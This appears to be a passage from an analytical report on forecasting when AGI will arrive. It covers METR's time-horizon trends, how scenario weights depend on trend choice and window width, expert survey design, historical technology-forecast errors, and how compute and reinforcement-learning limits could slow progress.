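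The answer also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no agreed scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. Whether progress looks faster or slower therefore depends on the measure. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. METR's fit from 2023 crosses almost all of that stretch, because GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes. This could explain part of the apparent speed-up, but not all of it, because the horizon also grew quickly above the flat stretch. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 114 days.

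Other measures of the same years differ on whether the pace of progress changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a speed-up there. Naam found that in real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. A forecaster who took that slower growth as the trend would call METR's long-run pace fast.

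The comparison period can also change whether progress counts as slow, on-trend or fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found a 1.9-times speed-up at Anthropic on the company's own index of benchmarks. But METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Time horizons, by contrast, have grown faster since 2023 than they did before.

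The 1.9 figure also depends on unreleased models. An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer models that were not yet public. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders judging whether progress is on trend may therefore be relying on out-of-date data.

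Forecasters can also choose different shapes for the trend. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity by a fixed date. METR has also seen no slowing that would justify an S-curve. But fits that start from later data give shorter doubling times, and a forecaster could treat that shortening as the trend. Someone who expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before would count a steady five months per doubling as slow, because AI would arrive over a year later than they expected.

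One new model seldom shows which trend is right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. Over that period, the longest fit predicts growth to 7.0 hours and the fit from 2024 predicts growth to 9.7 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, above both predictions, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes them. Later models may not make the question easier, because the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the title of METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

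Forecasters can avoid committing to one fit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised the estimate because growth might have sped up. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. Her approach still made the adjustment for the choice of trend visible, whereas an equal split around one trend date doesn't include such an adjustment.

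### How wide the trend window is

Widening the window of dates that count as "on trend" increases the probability assigned to that scenario, even if the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The invented forecast from the start of the report shows this if 2030 is the trend date.

| Years that count as on trend | Fast | On trend | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 only | 24% | 14% | 62% |
| 2029–2031 | 12% | 37% | 51% |
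| 2028–2032 | 4% | 53% | 43% |

Every row describes the same beliefs about every year, but the forecaster seems to expect a slowdown in the first row and to trust the trend in the last. Such weights convey very little without the window.

If the weights stay at one third, widening the on-trend window makes the forecast less certain in both directions, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the window contains only 2030, arrival is one-third likely by the end of 2029 and two-thirds likely by the end of 2030. If it runs from 2028 to 2032, those dates become the end of 2027 and the end of 2032.

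The window's position relative to the trend date has a similar effect. Alexander's window starts at his trend date, early 2031, so progress even slightly ahead of the trend counts as fast. A five-year window centred on that date would run from August 2028 to August 2033. Giving slow, on-trend and fast progress a third of the probability each would then put the median at the trend date, about two and a half years earlier than with Alexander's window.

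A forecaster can limit this freedom by taking the window from the measured uncertainty in the trend. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit from 2023 puts arrival in the worked example between August 2028 and October 2029. That window is only about fifteen months wide and allows for noise in the past data but not for later changes in pace, so a forecaster using it should probably give the trend scenario less than a third of the probability.

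### A panel that chose among three scenarios

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that AI progress by the end of 2030 would match each of three scenarios it described as slow, moderate and rapid. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

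In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. Some homes have robots that can slowly load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer.

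*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 forum post, objected that even the slow scenario described AI close to AGI. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the choices might have raised everyone's idea of a normal outcome. The critic wanted the slowest scenario to be one in which AI barely improved.

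One of the institute's researchers, replying in a personal capacity, said that panelists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* events, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the extremes. The researcher added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

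Both complaints have some basis, because the scenario is slow on the software trend but looks ambitious for household robots. At METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would take about a year to grow from GPT-5's level in August 2025 to eight hours, so the software part of the "slow" scenario was due in 2026, more than four years before the scenario's date. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's estimate in February. However, METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and OpenAI's agents still fail most real research tasks of four to eight hours. On robots, the critic noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect comparable ones until mid-2032.

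The second objection was about what the percentages meant. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist who saw a 28% chance of slow progress, and expected everyone to recognise it if it happened, could answer 28%. So could a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected 28% of the panel to call it slow.

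The researcher defended the format because the panel's eventual vote lets the institute score the answers and reward accuracy. But the institute accepted that its summary needed changing, and by 2 December 2025 its report stated that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would say events most closely matched the rapid scenario. The 28%, 49% and 23% are predictions about a vote, so they can't be used directly as weights on slow, on-trend and fast progress.

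Small changes of wording have mattered even more in other surveys. The critic pointed to the AI Impacts survey, where asking when AI could do all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" moved the median date by 69 years. The institute's researcher thought it debatable whether the two questions mean the same thing, but agreed that wording always has some effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that expectations rose somewhat on a ten-level scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, went from 7.50 to 7.89.

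The panel also gave dates for AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Assuming most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, the median expert expected them to do so by 2050, fourteen years after Alexander's window ends. The institute's definition is stricter than his, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these experts put well over half their probability on what he would call slow progress.

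### What the equal split is good for

The equal split is most useful as a challenge to someone who puts nearly everything on one scenario. Changing the number of scenarios moved the chance of arrival by the end of the window between 1/2 and 3/4. To get down to 10% with equal weights, a forecaster would have to list nine kinds of slow progress for every one that wasn't slow. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036 therefore can't be relying on ignorance and must have some positive reason to expect delay. A forecaster who is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by then must likewise have some positive reason to expect it.

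The Brier score can show how good a forecaster's reason for departing from equal thirds has to be. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the scenario that occurred and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Equal thirds always score 0.67. A forecaster who gives 90% to slow progress and 5% to each alternative scores 0.015 if progress is slow and 1.715 if it isn't. On average, this forecast scores better than equal thirds only if the true chance of slow progress is above about 62%, so the forecaster doesn't need the 90% to be exactly right but does need grounds for thinking slow progress clearly more likely than not.

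The challenge is fair only if the window is wide enough for on-trend progress to be a serious possibility. As the invented forecast showed, a forecaster can reasonably put 86% of the probability outside "on trend" when the window is a single year. Alexander's window is easily wide enough, since it includes progress at half the speed he assumed.

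## How well trends have held, and how forecasts from them have done

Equal thirds suit someone with no evidence about the pace of progress, but there is some. Researchers have tested how well trends in past technologies would have predicted later progress. Forecasters have also made enough predictions about AI since 2020 to show which way they tend to be wrong.

### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

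Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and beer. Most of the data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only data from the previous five years, by extending the average rate of change, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every technology and starting year, up to 20 years ahead, produced 6,391 forecasts.

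Their model treats progress as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and later years don't make up for a bad one. In the simplest version, the error of a forecast has a variance of about:

σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and *m* is the number of years of past data used. The first term covers future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second covers error in the estimated rate, which adds the same amount every year and so comes to dominate long forecasts. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data.

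The time-horizon trend began in 2019, so it had about seven years of data in 2026. With *m* at seven, the typical error is 1.1σ after one year, 2.9σ after five and 4.9σ after ten. A trend that starts in 2024 has only two years of data, so a five-year forecast from it has twice the variance of one from the seven-year trend. Testing more models within those two years would hardly help, because in a random walk the estimated rate depends only on the first and last points.

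The real errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the formula predicts, but their average square was about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one bad year following another, and Farmer and Lafond matched the data well once they allowed for this. They found no significant bias towards slow or fast progress in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of their data series were long enough to test this. Several technologies clearly changed trend, which added to the measured errors, but these breaks weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

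### From forecast errors to weights

Farmer and Lafond's numbers can give rough weights for slow, on-trend and fast progress, though they did not sort their results this way. They found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with yearly shocks of about 0.76 times the yearly rate of progress. The table applies that ratio to a trend date five years away, using seven years of past data and the allowance for shocks that come in runs. Some rows do not sum to 100% because of rounding.

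| Dates that count as on trend | Fast | On trend | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 months of the trend date | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| Within two years of the trend date | 17% | 52% | 30% |
| From the trend date to five years after it (Alexander's window) | 50% | 32% | 18% |

Giving slow, on-trend and fast progress a one-third chance each is close to the historical record if "on-trend" means within 15 months of the trend date. Equal thirds are too pessimistic with Alexander's window, which starts on the trend date. Ordinary technologies would be ahead of that window half the time and behind it only about 18% of the time.

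These weights depend on extrapolating far beyond the data. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and the fastest-improving of their 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a bit more than half each year. At Alexander's pace, the length of tasks AI can do grows more than fivefold a year. Nobody knows whether the ratio of 0.76 still applies at that speed.

Extrapolating a second quantity and checking whether the dates agree may not make a forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's three trends could likewise agree on a date and all be wrong.

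### Sudden jumps and changes of rate

Progress can also leap ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts, a research group, searched 38 historical trends for such leaps. The group called a jump large if one event produced more than a century of progress on the old trend. Ten events met that standard in trends clear enough to leave little doubt. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

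Another five events each clearly brought 10 to 100 years of progress. A further 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead of the group's best extrapolation, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much.

Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. Grace treats that figure as an upper limit, since people suggested many of the trends because they expected to find a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, with big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of those would pass the AI Impacts test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The trends also cover very long periods, and Grace puts the average rate of large jumps at 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade.

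AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of the AI trends it studied. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

But AI could also arrive years early through a lasting change in the rate of progress, and such changes were more common than jumps of a century's progress in one step. Grace saw at least one fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 the change coincided with a jump. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years.

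Fast growth has not always lasted. The Egyptians went from buildings about 13 metres tall to a pyramid of 146.5 metres within roughly a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The size of British warships grew at an accelerating rate until the 1860s, on a curve that implied infinitely large ships by the end of that decade. The *Great Eastern*, launched shortly before the 1860s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. People who expect AI progress to keep accelerating are extending a similar curve.

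Grace doesn't say how many changes of rate were speed-ups and how many were slowdowns, and Farmer and Lafond don't count breaks at all. The historical data therefore show how large forecasting errors tend to be, but not what share of trends slowed, held or sped up over a fixed period.

### The trends that people remember

Alexander's examples of reliable trends, such as Moore's law and solar panels, are famous because they lasted. Suppose every trend had a 50% chance of ending in each decade. Out of 100 trends, about six would survive for forty years, and those six would become the textbook examples. Anyone who looked only at those six would see trends that held in every decade, even though a trend had only a 50% chance of surviving each decade.

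Farmer and Lafond's data have a milder form of this problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, so they could have dropped one that got cheaper for ten years and then became expensive again, along with the forecasts that missed the reversal. Their main results held when they removed various technologies from the data, but this can't show what effect adding the missing ones would have had. They also chose their data mainly by what was available, and people may be less likely to keep records of a technology that doesn't improve. The real chance of slow progress is therefore probably somewhat higher than the 18% to 36% in the table.

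Selection can't explain how well a trend holds up after it is published. The time-horizon trend that METR published in March 2025 implied a horizon of about eight hours for November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly five times as long as the trend implied, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

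Some people who trust trends go further and claim that predictions of a trend's end fail more often than predictions that it will continue. Nobody seems to have collected enough predictions of both kinds to test this, and individual cases support both sides. Physicists thought the accepted theory of superconductivity ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, until a material discovered in the 1980s worked above 90. But forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, because the expected progress never came.

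The claim is partly true by arithmetic. Imagine a trend that lasts 50 years and two people who make a prediction every year. One always says the trend will continue past the end of the year, and is right 49 times. The other always says it will end that year, and is right once. But if the first person were asked each year whether the trend would last another 20 years, and always said yes, they would be right for the first 30 years and wrong for the last 20. A forecast of AGI in the 2030s depends on the trend holding for years, so the success of one-year predictions only weakly supports it.

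### How Bio Anchors missed the fast scenario

Cotra's Bio Anchors report went wrong mainly by underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold each year. Crox's later review, described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used data from 2020 to 2025 and put the rate at 10.7-fold. Her forecast required roughly trillionfold growth, which takes 22 years at the first rate and just under 12 at the second.

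Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get more out of the same amount of computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Her main source found that, as methods improved, the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to progress of 68% a year. She chose a lower figure partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, but could not yet do so for an AI as capable as the one she was forecasting.

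Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Her date was too late mainly because she misjudged how fast AI was improving, and it would have been too late even without any acceleration. The probability a forecaster gives to fast progress should cover such mistakes as well as real speed-ups. Otherwise, a forecaster who sees no reason for AI to accelerate will give the fast scenario too little probability.

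Cotra's model gave AGI a less than 10% chance of arriving by the dates that are now common median forecasts. She had allowed for a lot of uncertainty, but mostly about how much computation AGI would need. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values, which he thought made it overconfident.

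A simplified version of the model shows how using fixed values can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster estimates that AGI needs a trillionfold increase in effective compute, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000.

| Assumed growth per year | Chance of AGI within 12 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, treated as certain | 4% | 22 years |
| 10.7-fold, treated as certain | 55% | 12 years |
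| 3.6-fold with 75% probability, 10.7-fold with 25% | 17% | 19 years |

Allowing a one-in-four chance of the faster rate moves the median by only about two years, but it makes early arrival four times as likely. A forecaster who checked only the median could easily miss how much the fixed growth rate mattered. Cotra's tools for changing her assumptions let readers try faster growth themselves, but her headline probabilities didn't include that possibility.

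### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, giving a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

METR then had 19 software tasks in its suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon to more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long.

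Faisal reports a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the edge of her January range. With a month of the year left, her January median was about 0.7 doublings too low and her correction was about 1.3 doublings too high. The January forecast was therefore the better of the two so far, and a forecaster who responded to one striking model would have overshot.

The same result gives a rough test of METR's competing trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and each fit implies a different figure for a year later:

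| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

About 40 hours is close to the fit from 2023. Progress in 2026 was faster than the longest trend but slower than the shortest. The comparison is approximate because METR added longer tasks during the year and "about a work week" is a loose figure. Faisal also reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months, or around 110 days, which is between the two faster fits.

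### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* described month by month how AI might develop, so it is unusually easy to check. The AI Futures Project first estimated that actual progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the later estimate as 70% to 90%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its start would happen after 27 to 34 months.

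The scenario was too fast, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was meant to show the most likely course of events, which Todd notes was faster than its writers' median forecast. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore not necessarily slow by other standards. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low: it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

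The grade also depends on which measures go into it. Judging by how much AI speeds up AI research, Mowshowitz puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He relies on METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up at Anthropic (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

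Naam, who looks at ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google, thinks the opposite, that *AI 2027* was much too fast. These findings can all be true if AI is ahead of schedule on tests with clear answers and behind schedule on messier work. AGI would have to do well on both, so a forecaster who considers only the tests will give slow progress too little weight.

### Eighteen months of other forecasts

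In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with results and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
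|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
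| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | about 2054 (survey of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd made the first two forecasts in August 2025, and both were more optimistic than average. He had given AI only a 7% chance on the maths problem by the end of 2027.

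He traces his errors partly to the choice of trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new rates, but the new rate held. He also misjudged how test scores rise. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when the equivalent is a doubling, from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts turned out well. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median answers were mostly close. Respondents expected the best AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test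 of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. They missed by a wide margin only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

So the claim about "almost everyone" depends on which forecasters were asked. On FrontierMath, the survey's respondents expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later. But where the survey's forecasts were clearly wrong, they were also too low.

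Even skilled forecasters expected too little progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. On the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters and experts in each field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were much more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than simple algorithms.

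### A 2025 argument against dates before 2030

Shortly after METR published its trend, the forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that the trend did not justify expecting AGI before 2030. It relied on the "outside view", which means judging a case by broad patterns and similar past cases instead of a detailed theory of how it works. The post argued that interest rates would be very high if investors expected AGI soon, and they were not. It added that people had been wrongly predicting AGI since the 1960s and that surveys of experts and superforecasters pointed to something like 2050.

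The author also thought that people were misreading METR's chart. It had few data points, and its trend reached month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Inventing important new ideas takes people at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD, so the same trend suggested human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. To get earlier dates, forecasters also had to assume that AI would speed up its own development. The author considered this circular, because it assumes that the quick trial and error AI can help with is enough to reach AGI.

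Commenters replied that interest rates are a single number with many causes and are an even weaker guide than METR's chart. The author answered that neither was reliable and that the outside view was only a baseline.

In 2026 the author added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The author didn't specify in the note what was wrong, and 2030 has not come yet. But in 2025 the author had said that new insights from AI would be the most persuasive evidence, and that METR's results holding up would also count. Both have since happened.

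The post's reading of the chart was sound at the time. If the threshold is a four-year PhD, or 8,000 working hours, METR's original trend reaches it in mid-2032. With the 131-day doubling time from METR's later fit, the date is late 2029. The post was wrong mostly because progress sped up. Its author had taken the published trend as the outside-view forecast and given little probability to faster progress.

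### What the record implies for the weights

The AI record supports putting more weight on fast progress over the next year or two than most forecasters did in 2025. Their errors about AI's abilities were mostly underestimates, and the faster rate of progress since 2024 has continued. Forecasters who use METR's longest fit as the trend should expect progress to beat it for now, but those who use the fit from 2024 have no such reason, since progress in 2026 fell short of that fit.

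The record is much weaker evidence about the next decade, because nearly all the scored forecasts looked less than two years ahead. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, with seven years of data, the typical error at eight years is about three times the error at 18 months. The misses in Todd's table also mostly reflect a single event, the speed-up that began around 2024, so they aren't six independent tests. People who didn't expect the speed-up to last were bound to be wrong about many benchmarks at once.

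Seven years without a slowdown are weaker evidence against a future one than they seem. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a slowdown is either 5% or 15%, and at first considers both equally likely. The forecaster would put the chance of a slowdown within five years at 39%. Seven years without one are about twice as likely if the yearly chance is 5%, so the forecaster should raise the probability that 5% is the right figure from 50% to 69%. The chance of a slowdown in the next five years then falls only to 33%.

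The past record gives no evidence about some causes of a slowdown. If progress depends on a resource that will run short in 2030, AI would have improved just as quickly from 2019 to 2026 as with unlimited supplies, so more years of rapid progress before 2030 wouldn't make the shortage any less likely. To judge that risk, a forecaster has to examine the money, chips, data and research that produce the trend.

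## Reasons for expecting AI progress to slow down or speed up

AI companies have been rapidly increasing the computation, or compute, they use to train models and run experiments. Each further increase takes more money, chips and electricity, so this growth must slow eventually. How much the slowdown delays AGI depends on when it happens and on how closely AI's abilities follow compute.

### Limits on compute

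METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady and nearly equal rates until 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute drives the horizon. A system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

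yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *E* is experimental compute, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β, where λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. That rate can stay steady only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, which means algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. A compute slowdown therefore slows research as well as holding back training runs.

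Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily, Whitfill and colleagues treat the ratio of their growth rates as fixed and use it to forecast:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. The team applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches that horizon at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies.

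Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of their doublings fall after the slowdown. The worked example, with a horizon of 6 hours in February 2026 that doubles every five months, shows the same pattern if compute growth halves at the start of 2028:

| Threshold | Trend unchanged | Compute growth halves in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | February 2028 | March 2028 | 1 month |
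| One working year | August 2029 | March 2031 | 19 months |
| Ten working years | around the end of 2030 | around the end of 2033 | 3 years |

None of these delays extends past early 2036, when Alexander's window ends. Compute growth would have to fall to a fifth of its old rate in 2028, from more than tripling each year to rising by about 27%, to delay a horizon of one working year beyond that date. For a horizon of ten working years, a fall to a little over a third of the old rate would be enough. A forecaster who uses compute limits to justify a high probability of slow progress therefore needs to assume that compute growth nearly stalls or set a high horizon threshold.

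The evidence for the fixed ratio is suggestive. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share the same algorithms. In both families, the horizon rose with compute at a similar rate over about four orders of magnitude, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

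A bigger weakness is the assumption that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The model therefore can't account for AI speeding up AI research by supplying more labour. In an appendix the team adds labour to the model, and growth in the number of researchers then partly offsets a compute slowdown. The original rule still holds if labour growth slows along with compute growth, as it might if a lack of money caused both. It would fail if AI supplied much more research labour while chips became scarce.

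The timing of any slowdown depends partly on revenue, which pays for compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 projections may therefore understate what the industry can afford. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so extra revenue can't quickly relieve shortages of chips and power.

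METR looked for limits on AI progress inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. METR isn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. Still, forecasters have little reason to expect compute to slow progress before late 2027, and much more reason to expect it to do so around 2030.

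### One-off gains from reinforcement learning

Progress could also slow sooner for another reason. Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. If the acceleration came from scaling up this kind of training from a very small base, companies can't keep scaling it up that quickly for long.

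Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 100 units to 109. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

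In early 2026, some forecasters expected companies to reach this point within about a year and the doubling time to return to seven months by 2027. If that change came at the start of 2027 in the worked example, a working-year horizon would arrive in August 2030, a year late. The delay is modest because AI would keep its earlier gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, the horizon is about ten times longer than it would have been.

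The 2026 results suggest a partial slowdown at most, since the horizon grew more slowly than METR's fit from 2024 but much faster than one doubling every seven months. Growth can also come from pretraining. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but changed their mind partly because companies seemed about to expand pretraining.

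The same researcher expects a longer delay for work that depends on judgment. Reinforcement learning improves judgment mainly in the fields where companies apply it. Elsewhere AI relies on pretraining, which the researcher thinks is improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If AGI needs that kind of judgment and the horizon for it doubles every 10 to 15 months, the worked example reaches its threshold between early 2033 and mid-2036 instead of in August 2029. Mid-2036 falls in the slow scenario.

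### The gap between benchmarks and real work

OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks that their own staff give it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do. He puts the 80%-success horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools.

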